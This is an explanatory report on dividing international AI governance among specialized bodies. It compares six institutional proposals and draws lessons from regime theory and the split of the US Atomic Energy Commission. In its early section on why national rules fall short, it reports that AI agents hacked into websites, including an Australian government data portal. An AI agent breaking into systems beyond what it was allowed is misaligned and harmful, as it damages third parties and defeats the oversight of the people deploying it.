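# Dividing international AI governance among specialized institutions

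## What dividing international AI governance means

International AI governance consists of the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Managing it requires assessing the risks, writing standards, and checking that companies and governments follow them. Each of these jobs is a governance function. Some proposals would give nearly all of these functions to a single world agency. Others would divide them among separate bodies under an agreed plan, an arrangement called functional division.

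### Why national rules may not be enough

A company in one country can sell access to its AI model nearly everywhere, and accidents or deliberate misuse can do damage far from where the company built it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give the examples of models that invent dangerous chemicals or write code for attacks on critical infrastructure. They conclude that national regulation may fail to manage such risks even inside the country that passes it, because laxer laws elsewhere still affect a state with strict ones. In a 2026 case, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia could not have prevented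 this by regulating Australian developers, because OpenAI is an American company.

Competition adds a second problem, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose two rival states each host a leading AI company, and an extra round of safety testing costs each state 10 in delay and lost business. Testing one company's model prevents expected harm worth 40: 8 in the home state, 8 in the rival state and 24 in the rest of the world. A state that tests alone loses 10 to avoid 8 in harm to itself, so it has no reason to test. If both test, each avoids 16 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 6. But a state that secretly skips the test while its rival tests avoids 8 at no cost, which is better than 6. Both states therefore have reason to agree to test, but each also has reason to cheat, so an agreement that nobody can check may not last. Countries without a leading AI company would suffer 60% of the harm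 and have no say in either state's decision.

How closely real states resemble this is uncertain. If 12 of the 40 fell at home instead of 8, each state would test without any treaty. Some testing already happens without one. British and American government institutes both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories, as Accascina notes in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026). Ho and colleagues also allow that the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers. But they observe that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, which is evidence of the pressure but not of how far governments will give in to it. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)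 reports.

### Nine governance functions

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that states might want some international body to perform, but none of them covers dealing with an incident already under way. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, includes "stabilization and emergency response" among its seven institutional models, and this report adds it as a ninth function.

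- Safety research: finding out how AI systems go wrong or help people do harm, and how to prevent it. A team that works out a reliable test for whether a model can guide a beginner through making a toxin, and then publishes the test, is doing safety research.
- Consensus on opportunities and risks: bringing experts from many countries to a common account of what AI can do and what might go wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has this job in climate policy, where 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one of its recent assessments.
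- Development: building frontier AI. Several governments might pool money, chips and engineers to train a model that none of them could afford alone.
- Access: getting AI to people who would otherwise go without it, and helping them make use of it. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of AI processors for this purpose, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
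- Standards: setting out how developers should build, test and release AI, and how governments should regulate it. A standard might say which tests a model has to pass before release.
- Implementation support: helping governments and companies put a standard into practice. Experts might spend six months in a ministry that has never tested a model and train its staff to do it.
- Compliance monitoring: checking, through audits, evaluations, certificates or licences, whether the parties keep to a standard or an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do this in nuclear facilities.
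- Control of inputs: managing or tracking the ingredients of dangerous systems, such as chips, data and the models themselves. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports fresh American curbs on AI chips in November 2026.
- Emergency response: limiting the damage once an incident has begun. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital network, a duty officer in one country needs to reach a counterpart in the other within the hour.

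Compliance monitoring covers a particularly wide range of practices. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The International Civil Aviation Organization goes further by checking whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would enter large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as checks become more intrusive. Verification is narrower than monitoring because it requires evidence that other parties can trust, which a state's report on itself often doesn't provide.

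Ho and colleagues also match their eight functions to four objectives. They judge that harmonizing regulation needs only standards and implementation support. Spreading beneficial technology needs consensus-building, access and perhaps joint development, but no monitoring. Managing geopolitical rivalry needs monitoring and control of inputs, but no standard-setting. That last entry is debatable because inspectors need some rule to check against, although a treaty could supply it. If different goals call for different functions, one body does not have to perform them all, though this does not show that dividing them would be better. Ho and colleagues spread the eight functions across four bodies and leave open whether another grouping would work better.

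### One agency, a planned division or a regime complex

Centralization means placing most governance functions for a problem in one international body. A functional division deliberately places them in different bodies. To work, it also needs linkage mechanisms, which are rules or arrangements that make one body's output an input, duty or trigger for another. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions, with no ranking among them, that govern the same broad issue. Regime complexes usually grow without anyone designing them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how this has happened with AI, as existing organizations added the subject to their agendas and states set up new forums.

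Fragmentation means that several bodies cover the same problem without an agreed division of work. An unplanned regime complex is fragmented, but states could fix this and keep the complex by agreeing which existing institution does what, without putting any of them in charge. Maas and Villalobos raise the possibility of other intermediate forms, including one or more new institutions that orchestrate the work of many others and "hybrid" institutions that combine two mandates, as the IAEA does.

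An invented case shows how the three arrangements differ. A company in country A tests its newest model and discovers that the model can find and exploit flaws in power station control software with very little human help. Power companies in eighty countries use that software.

With a single agency, the company or its government reports the finding to that agency. The agency's scientists repeat the test, its emergency staff warn the power companies, its rule-writers draft a limit on the release of such models, and its inspectors later visit the company to check whether it is complying. One director can start all of this in a morning, and the scientists can talk directly to the inspectors. But if country A never joined the agency, or has the votes to block the director, or if the scientists misjudge the test, then the warning, the rule and the inspection all fail.

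Under a planned division, the report goes to a scientific body. Once that body confirms the finding, prior agreements require the others to act: the emergency body must warn the affected states within 24 hours, the standard-setter must start work on a rule within 60 days, and the verification body must add the rule to its inspections once the rule is ready. The bodies can have different members, so country A might refuse inspectors and still take part in the emergency system. The system is weakest where one body relies on another. The scientific body may describe the capability as "serious" when the emergency body's charter covers only "critical" ones. The scientific body's confidentiality rules may forbid it to share company secrets that the inspectors need. Each body may also assume that another is already acting.

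In an unplanned regime complex, the company tells its own government's testing institute, perhaps under a voluntary agreement, and the institute tells partners in two or three friendly countries. The government may also tell a rival country through a hotline. An expert panel covers the issue in its next report, and two standards organizations begin separate drafts. A power company in a country outside these arrangements learns about it from the newspaper, because nobody had a duty to warn it. The system still has advantages, since it requires no comprehensive international agreement, most of its parts already exist, and another body may step in when one fails to act.

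### The position at the end of 2026

International bodies already exist for some functions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance work on consensus about risks. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set standards. The AI for Good Global Commission and a UN-supported capacity-building network work on access and implementation support, and a network of national AI safety institutes works on safety research. No international body is known to develop frontier AI, monitor compliance, control inputs or run emergency response. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but the organization's aims are too general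 to place it under any one function.

Most of the missing functions require contact with the companies themselves. In a July 2026 opinion piece, Accascina complained that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and that countries share no infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but it links only those two governments. The Straits Times reported in November that observers were still asking what would count as an incident and who would operate the channel on each side.

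Participation is also limited. The UN's advisers counted hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles, yet Natorski finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones. The Global Dialogue has begun to bring in more countries. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Attending a dialogue is a modest form of participation, but countries without frontier companies do have something at stake, as the hacked Australian portal shows.

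At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and, as Xinhua reports, to finish it within a year. allAfrica's list of what he wanted in the framework includes common approaches to testing, clear standards, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the measures. The list does not assign these functions to any body.

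A single agency would settle which institution does what, but it seems unlikely that states could agree to create one. Annalena Baerbock, as president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). In November 2026 a UN committee approved, by 79 votes to 57, a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, 2026, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). States that disagree this much about who should host a discussion are probably far from agreeing to an agency with inspectors.

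A planned division faces the same political obstacles, however, and may need several agreements where a single agency needs one. Maas and Villalobos note that states have for some years tended to extend or adapt existing institutions instead of founding new ones, which favours the regime complex by default. The question is whether separate, deliberately linked bodies can do what a single agency would do, with fewer drawbacks or less risk. They would have to come close to the agency's speed and ease of sharing information while avoiding its single point of failure. They would also have to do clearly better than the existing, unplanned collection of bodies, or the effort of negotiating a plan would be hard to justify.

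## The main proposals and how they assign the work

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers, a Canadian think tank and a UN advisory group published plans to divide international AI governance among several bodies. Six of these plans differ in which bodies they create, what each body does, who makes decisions and how work passes from one body to the next. The bodies' names can mislead, because a "commission" is a panel of scientific advisers in two of the plans and a regulator in a third.

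### Plans built around the United Nations

Kemp and colleagues sent one of the earliest plans to a UN panel in 2019, under the title *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The plan proposes three bodies. An intergovernmental panel would build consensus about what AI can do and where it is heading, and a UN research organization would develop AI in the public interest. A law coordinator would track existing rules and encourage states to negotiate new ones where it found gaps. The coordinator would be a coordinating hub, a body that brings other institutions together and finds gaps but writes few rules itself. *International AI Institutions*, a review by Maas and Villalobos, adds that the intergovernmental panel would publish a broad assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues in between.

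States would still make all the decisions under this plan, and the bodies' only link would be the information they share. If the panel found that AI systems could help a beginner design a toxin, the law coordinator would have good grounds to call for a treaty, but no state would have to negotiate one.

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, returned to the idea of a hub in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, a network to build skills in poorer countries, a global fund to widen access, a framework for sharing training data and an exchange for standards. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate them. The standards exchange would collect and compare standards from existing bodies, which would continue to write them.

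None of these bodies could give orders to a state or a company. The advisers considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but chose not to recommend one yet and left the option open in case the risks became more serious. Of the six plans, theirs has come closest to being carried out, since the panel, the dialogue and a capacity-building network already exist. But these were some of the easiest parts to agree on, so their creation is weak evidence that states would accept inspectors.

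### Plans that add rules and monitoring

Ho and colleagues go further by including bodies that could constrain governments and companies. Their Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to societies that lack them, while an AI Safety Project would gather researchers to work on technical safety. The paper's summary table also lists control of inputs as a function of the Governance Organization, although the text mostly discusses its other three functions.

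No common authority would oversee the four bodies. Governments would set up the Commission, ideally with broad geographic representation among its decision-makers and mostly scientists in its working groups. Governments could run the Governance Organization alone or with companies and civil society. The Collaborative would be a public-private partnership. Ho and colleagues expect the Safety Project to start with those most worried about frontier risks, such as the British and American governments and the AI laboratories, and to broaden its membership later.

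They suggest two links that could be effective. One is to share the Collaborative's technology only with countries that take part in the governance regime. Suppose a country without an AI industry wants a model to help run its hospitals. The Collaborative could supply one if the country adopts the Governance Organization's standards. This would give the country a reason to join, but the United States and China already have such models and would gain little from the offer.

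The other link targets countries that sell AI. States could refuse to import AI from any country that the Governance Organization has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified. A frontier company would then lose customers if its country stayed out of the certification system. The threat works only if large markets take part, and a government that relies on American models may hesitate to ban them.

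Ho and colleagues do not claim that this grouping is the best one, and they discuss merging some of the bodies. They call the Commission and the Safety Project "an obvious pairing" because a body that summarizes research could also conduct it. The Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and could grow into the Safety Project. If both mergers happened, three of the four bodies would become one, leaving only the Governance Organization separate. The firmest boundary in their plan is therefore between research and distribution on one side and rule-making and enforcement on the other. They sort their eight functions under the same two headings.

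*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Suleyman, divides the work by membership as well as by function. A global scientific body would advise governments on basic questions such as what AI is and which policy problems it creates. The United States and China would manage their rivalry and the spread of dangerous systems through an arrangement modelled on arms control. A Geotechnology Stability Board would deal with crises that AI causes. It would be based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators.

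Here, who decides differs from body to body. Each of the two rivals could veto action by the arms-control arrangement, but neither could use that veto to stop the scientific body from publishing. According to a passage of the plan quoted by Maas and Villalobos, the scientific reports "could inform multilateral and multistakeholder negotiations on AI". This is the same kind of loose link as in the plan by Kemp and colleagues. Countries outside the arms-control arrangement would have to rely on a bargain they had no part in making.

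### Plans that restrict the most dangerous systems

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the plan with the most explicit chain of responsibility. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty in which states first agree on objectives and procedures and then negotiate specific commitments in separate protocols. They want a protocol on catastrophic risks to come early. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

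- Negligible risk: no common international restrictions.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities can issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until better safety methods exist.

Five bodies would operate the tiers. A council of political decision-makers would set the thresholds between them. A scientific commission would estimate how risky particular kinds of systems are and keep the estimates up to date. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national organizations that license and audit developers, and monitor whether states comply. In countries without an accredited organization, the agency would license and audit developers itself. The laboratory would build the systems that are too risky for companies,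 and an adjudicator would hear disputes.

An example with invented numbers shows how these bodies would depend on one another. Suppose the council allows a company to build a system only if the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from it is below 1 in 10,000. (Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite this figure as a typical limit for severe core damage in nuclear plants, to illustrate how other industries set tolerances.) The commission estimates the risk from a company's planned model at between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the most conservative estimates to guide decisions where the science is unsettled, so the company is judged on the 1 in 2,000 figure and cannot get a licence.

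The joint laboratory might still be able to build the model, but only if the agency recommended it, the potential benefits justified it and the council authorized it. If the company's government let the company build it anyway, the agency's monitors should notice and the agency would recommend a penalty. The government could take the matter to the adjudicator, which would send its findings and recommended remedies back to the council.

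The council therefore acts at the beginning, middle and end of the process. The plan divides the scientific, technical and judicial work but keeps most political authority in one place, so it resembles a single organization with several departments. If the council were deadlocked, the agency could keep supervising existing licences, but nobody could change a threshold or authorize new work in the laboratory. The two bodies' enforcement roles also overlap. The agency recommends measures to member states while the council decides on actions, and the plan does not explain what happens if a state follows the agency's advice before the council has met.

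Each body's workload would depend on how the technology develops. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe one future in which AI advances slowly and safety methods improve, so national regulators handle nearly everything and the joint laboratory has little to do. In another, capabilities advance faster than safety methods. Only the laboratory would then have access to many advanced systems, and even it would refrain from training the most powerful ones. Keeping the same five bodies in both cases avoids new negotiations during a crisis, but it means maintaining institutions that may be mostly idle.

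*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, has a stricter aim: to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for twenty years. Its International AI Safety Commission would limit the computing power used for AI and oversee compliance. A joint laboratory would carry out advanced research under international control, and a tribunal would settle disputes. These three bodies closely resemble CIGI's agency, laboratory and adjudicator. The computing limits are the main links between the institutions, because they determine what companies may do and what only the laboratory may attempt.

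### The functions side by side

The table lists the nine governance functions and the body that would have each as a main task. A dash means no body in the plan has that function as a main task.

| Function | Kemp and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Bremmer and Suleyman | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | UN advisory body | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | — | AI Safety Project | — | Laboratory | — | Joint laboratory |
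| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental panel | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific body | Commission | Scientific panel, policy dialogue | — |
| Development | Research organization | Frontier AI Collaborative | — | Laboratory | — | Joint laboratory |
| Access | — | Frontier AI Collaborative | — | Left to other protocols | Global fund, data framework | — |
| Standards | Law coordinator (encourages treaties) | Governance Organization | — | Agency | Standards exchange (collects them) | Safety Commission |
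| Implementation support | — | Governance Organization | — | Agency | Capacity network | — |
| Compliance monitoring | — | Governance Organization (perhaps) | US–China arrangement | Agency | — | Safety Commission |
| Control of inputs | — | Governance Organization | US–China arrangement | Agency | — | Safety Commission |
| Emergency response | — | — | Geotechnology Stability Board | — | — | — |

Five of the six plans have a body for scientific consensus, the function they most often separate from the rest. They separate rule-writing from compliance checks much less often. Ho and colleagues, Cass-Beggs and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* each put standards, compliance monitoring and control of inputs in a single body, so none of these three plans has an independent inspectorate.

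The largest gap is emergency response. In the hypothetical case of a model that can break into power station software, Ho and colleagues' Commission could study the finding and their Governance Organization could draft a standard. CIGI's commission could move the model into a higher risk tier. But neither plan requires any body to warn the power companies immediately. Ho and colleagues imagine the Collaborative using its own AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which might help if it knew about the problem and had permission to act. Only Bremmer and Suleyman propose a body whose main job is handling crises.

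Most of the plans are also vague about how decisions would be made. CIGI's council would hold great power, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not settle how many votes it would take to move a threshold, or which states would cast them. If the council required consensus, one leading AI company's home government could keep that company's model in the licensed tier permanently. With a simple majority, states without any AI industry could prohibit the model over the objections of every state that has one, and the objecting states might then leave. Maas and Villalobos list the choice between consensus and majority voting among the open questions for any new AI institution.

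The plans also include little detail on timing. Unlike the others, CIGI's design specifies who advises whom, but it sets no deadline for the council to respond to the commission. Without a deadline, this link can fail unnoticed. The commission could raise its risk estimate in January and the council could still be discussing it in June, while the model remained in use.

### Which models were common in 2023

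Maas and Villalobos sort the 49 proposals in their 2023 review into seven models, according to the institution's main job: establishing what scientists agree on, getting governments to agree on norms, aligning national policies, enforcing rules, handling emergencies, doing research jointly, or sharing AI and its benefits. They also found 35 existing or past institutions commonly cited as precedents and added 24 that are rarely mentioned.

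Seven of the 49 proposals follow the scientific model, which attracted interest early. In 2018, France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which later became the Global Partnership on AI. Kemp and colleagues and Mialhe each argued for a panel of the same name. Ho and colleagues, Bremmer and Suleyman, and a group led by Bak-Coleman each described a scientific body, and Mulgan and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory. Seven is also the average number of proposals for each of the seven models, so the count shows steady interest in the scientific model but does not make it the dominant one.

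Counts like these are a rough guide, because three of the seven versions are variations on the same panel, while Ho and colleagues' single plan has bodies that fit at least four of the models. A single label can also cover several kinds of work. Mulgan and colleagues' observatory counts as a scientific body, but besides publishing an annual report, it would run a database of AI incidents, keep a register of important AI systems and help governments draft laws. Keeping a register is close to monitoring, and helping to draft laws is implementation support.

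The count also leaves out three approaches that need no new international institution: relying on strong national laws to have effects abroad, applying existing international law to AI, and adapting existing organizations. A proposal to give AI duties to the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, would not be among the 49. The total reflects how much researchers and public figures were thinking about new bodies in 2023, not how many governments would have paid for one.

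### Two designs that bundle the functions

Some proposals assign all the work to a single institution. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States that joined would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI and would keep advanced chips in facilities open to monitoring. One agency would track the chips, verify compliance and revise the technical limits as training methods improve.

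The case for a single body is fairly strong when the goal is this narrow. If researchers discover how to train a dangerous model with half the computing power, the limit has to fall and inspectors have to look for smaller facilities, preferably in the same week. A single agency can make both changes without waiting for another organization to agree. The treaty has less need for the other functions because it aims to stop a technology, not to spread or improve it, so its design is poor evidence for how to organize a system with wider aims.

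Governments have also shown interest in a bundled institution. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a declaration with 22 signatories. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

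Convening states when a threshold is reached would be a linkage mechanism, since a technical finding would trigger a political meeting. The declaration does not say who would make the finding. It calls for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess a model, but an evaluator working for the developer might be slow to report a result that would lead to a meeting of twenty governments. The declaration assigns work on standards both to governments and regional organizations and to the new institution. Its phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or accrediting national auditors, as CIGI's agency would. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the declaration is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

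The leaders behind it may not have settled on one body either. Anews reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But in the Finnish president's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb spoke of international bodies, in the plural, that could set standards, monitor their verification and convene states. The plural may be loose wording, but it would also fit an arrangement that divides the declaration's three tasks among three institutions.

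The proposed body's institutional home is also undecided. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb would personally prefer something like the atomic energy agency within the UN, but he wants to keep other options available so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused. A UN agency would normally be a universal body, which any state may join, while the G7 is a club limited to states that pass some test of capability, shared values or region.

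The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either one more country had joined by then or the count included Finland twice. The declaration remains open for signature, but no later signatory is known by name.

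The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, and DCNews notes that Italy and Poland were also absent. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the declaration the day it launched, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The signatories could found an institution that writes standards without the United States or China, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the American and Chinese laboratories where most frontier AI is built. The signatories' best leverage might be the import restrictions that Ho and colleagues describe, since several of them belong to the European Union's large market, but the declaration does not mention any.

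Some of its less ambitious requests have already gained wider support. On 9 November 2026, Finland joined other governments, researchers and leading AI companies in a separate declaration in Paris. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. A company can keep both pledges without a new international institution.

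Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the search for a new institution is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws against hacking and to hold developers liable, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His point about delay applies at least as strongly to divided plans that need several agreements. But states could bring those agreements into force one at a time, and start sharing incident reports while they are still arguing about inspectors. They could also enforce existing law in the meantime, though that depends on whether the governments that host the companies are willing to prosecute them.

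## Which functions belong in the same body

Ho and colleagues grouped their functions by looking for synergies and for existing organizations that combine them. That is a reasonable start, but two functions can help each other and still do badly under the same director.

### Six tests for a pair of functions

A designer deciding whether two functions should share a body can check six things:

- Shared information and staff: two functions gain from sharing a body if each uses the other's findings every day, or if both need the same few experts. Few people can work out whether a model would help someone make a toxin, and three bodies competing for them may each hire too few.
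- Conflict of interest: a body should not hold two functions if doing one honestly would embarrass it in the other. If a laboratory that develops AI also employs the inspectors, a report that its newest model is unsafe costs their own employer money and reputation.
- Speed: a warning about an attack has to go out within hours, while a standard that eighty countries will accept may take two years. The consultation that makes the standard fair would make the warning useless.
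- Secrecy: inspectors see company code and perhaps state secrets, and Ho and colleagues expect some governments to worry that inspections will expose those secrets to adversaries. Scientists who assess risks have to publish their evidence so that others can check it.
- Membership: some functions need nearly every country to take part, while others need only the few countries with large data centres. A body that combines both kinds must pick one membership or run a complicated system of partial ones.
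- Damage from failure: a designer should ask what else stops working if the body deadlocks or a major state leaves. If a country quits over an inspection and the same body issues emergency warnings, that country's hospitals may stop receiving them.

Of these tests, only the need to share information and staff gives a reason to join two functions, while matching needs for speed, secrecy and membership just remove obstacles. Separate bodies can still get some of that sharing through a linkage mechanism, such as lending each other staff or agreeing to exchange data. A conflict of interest within one body is harder to fix by agreement, because the people who would have to carry out the agreement are the ones with the conflict.

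This biases the tests towards separation, so a designer should also count the links between bodies. Three bodies form three pairs that might need a link, and five bodies form ten. States have to negotiate each link, and any link can fail.

### Letting the task decide the form

These tests are based on functionalism, the view that an organization's form should follow from its task. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, applied it to world politics in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He proposed a separate agency for each need, covering whatever area its task required. One might run railways across a continent while another managed aviation worldwide. Rosenboim (2013) connects the idea to private business, which Mitrany, who also advised Unilever, saw as a successful model of cooperation across borders.

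Mitrany assumed that the experts in each agency could work out the right policy from the task itself. Several critics find this antidemocratic and naive, according to *International functionalism and democracy*. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* similarly faults him for implying that debates among experts can resolve political conflicts. The criticism applies to AI because experts can estimate the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, but they cannot determine from their expertise how large a chance is worth taking for better medicines. *International functionalism and democracy* treats Mitrany's faith in experts as an addition to functionalism, so someone designing AI institutions can drop it and still fit each body's authority to its function.

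Functionalism doesn't specify which features of a task should shape which features of a body. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that states design institutions to serve their own goals. (Snidal later helped write the four-body plan by Ho and colleagues.) They argue that five features of an institution should depend on the problem the states face: membership, the scope of issues, how far a single entity performs the tasks, control over decisions, and flexibility. The relevant aspects of the problem are the temptation to cheat, disagreement over how to divide the gains, the number and inequality of the states involved, and what those states are uncertain about.

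Several of their conjectures bear on which functions fit together. Membership should be more restricted where states are strongly tempted to cheat, because a club can deny its benefits to states that do not contribute. It can be broad where no state gains by deviating, as with many technical standards. A single entity is more useful for collecting information when states cannot see what others are doing or do not understand the problem well. States that contribute more should have more control, as the largest economies do at the International Monetary Fund.

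For AI, these conjectures imply different bodies for different functions. States would be strongly tempted to cheat on a limit on dangerous models, so verification might begin with a small group. The states with the largest data centres would probably also demand extra votes in that group, since they would host most of the inspections. A scientific assessment mainly deals with uncertainty about the technology, so its organizers have no reason to exclude anyone. If one body did both, its membership would be either too broad for inspection or too narrow for a trusted assessment.

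Standards are harder to classify because they create different incentives. A common format for incident reports resembles the technical standards that Koremenos and colleagues discuss, because a country gains little by using a different one. But a requirement to delay a model's release for extra tests costs money, so it creates the same temptation to cheat as any other costly rule.

Koremenos and colleagues also explain why states sometimes join issues they could handle separately. States that care about different things can trade concessions, and the threat of retaliation on one issue can enforce a promise on another. The countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property into the World Trade Organization (WTO) because it offered better enforcement than the World Intellectual Property Organization, the obvious place for the subject. Powerful states could undo a planned division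 for AI in the same way, by moving an issue to whichever body suited them. But joining issues makes negotiations longer and lets one state block the whole agreement to extract a concession. Failure on one issue can also spread to the rest, a danger the test of damage from failure is meant to identify.

### When states merge regimes

Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, model how states choose whether to integrate the regimes (the rules and institutions) that govern different issue areas or keep them separate. The states in the model disagree about how important cooperation is in each area. A spillover is positive when cooperation in one area helps states pursue their objectives in another, and negative when it hinders them. Johnson and Urpelainen conclude that only negative spillovers encourage integration, contrary to the conventional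 view that both kinds do. States integrate regimes to limit the harm that one does to the other.

Ozone protection illustrates the difference between side effects that help another regime's goals and those that harm them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy ozone and also warm the climate. The phase-out helped the climate whether or not anyone merged the ozone and climate regimes. But many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but still warm the climate. In 2016 states amended the Montreal Protocol to cut those too, so the ozone regime took on a climate task to address harm that its own phase-out had led to.

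If the same logic holds for governance functions, the fact that research helps standard-setters is a weak reason to put both functions in one body, since standard-setters can read published research. This extends the theory, however, because Johnson and Urpelainen explain how states combine issue areas, such as ozone and climate, not how they should divide research from inspection within one area. Their result also seems to contradict the test for conflicts of interest. Promoting a technology can impede its regulation, which looks like a negative spillover and therefore a reason to integrate the two, as the United States did with nuclear power for twenty years.

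### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. A 1954 law gave it two conflicting tasks, helping to build a private nuclear power industry and protecting the public from that industry's reactors. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out from under the manager who ran the rest of the agency, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation.

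Critics increasingly doubted that the commission would enforce safety rules that slowed the industry. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed. Even supporters of nuclear power came to want a separate regulator, since a safety approval did little good if the public did not trust the agency that gave it. The 1973 oil crisis added a different motive, because the government wanted one agency to lead research on all kinds of energy.

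The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Research and Development Administration received its research programmes, weapons work and national laboratories. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, so regulators no longer answered to people whose job was to make the industry grow.

The split left the regulator without direct control of the laboratories, so it had to set up a research office and buy much of its research from the promoter's laboratories. Many of its staff came from the old commission and brought their habits with them. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

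Critics later had the opposite complaint, that the regulator weighed a reactor's dangers and ignored its benefits. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. It is hard to say how much the split contributed to the industry's decline, because orders for new reactors were already collapsing in the mid-1970s as electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive.

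This history is compatible with Johnson and Urpelainen's result if there are two kinds of conflict. When two goals compete, such as cheap electricity and safety, somebody has to decide how much of each to accept, and a shared authority can do that. After 1974 Congress still had this role. When one function consists of judging another, a shared boss can weaken the judgement. A council could therefore weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, but an AI laboratory should not employ its own inspectors. (The International Atomic Energy Agency still combines promotion with inspection.)

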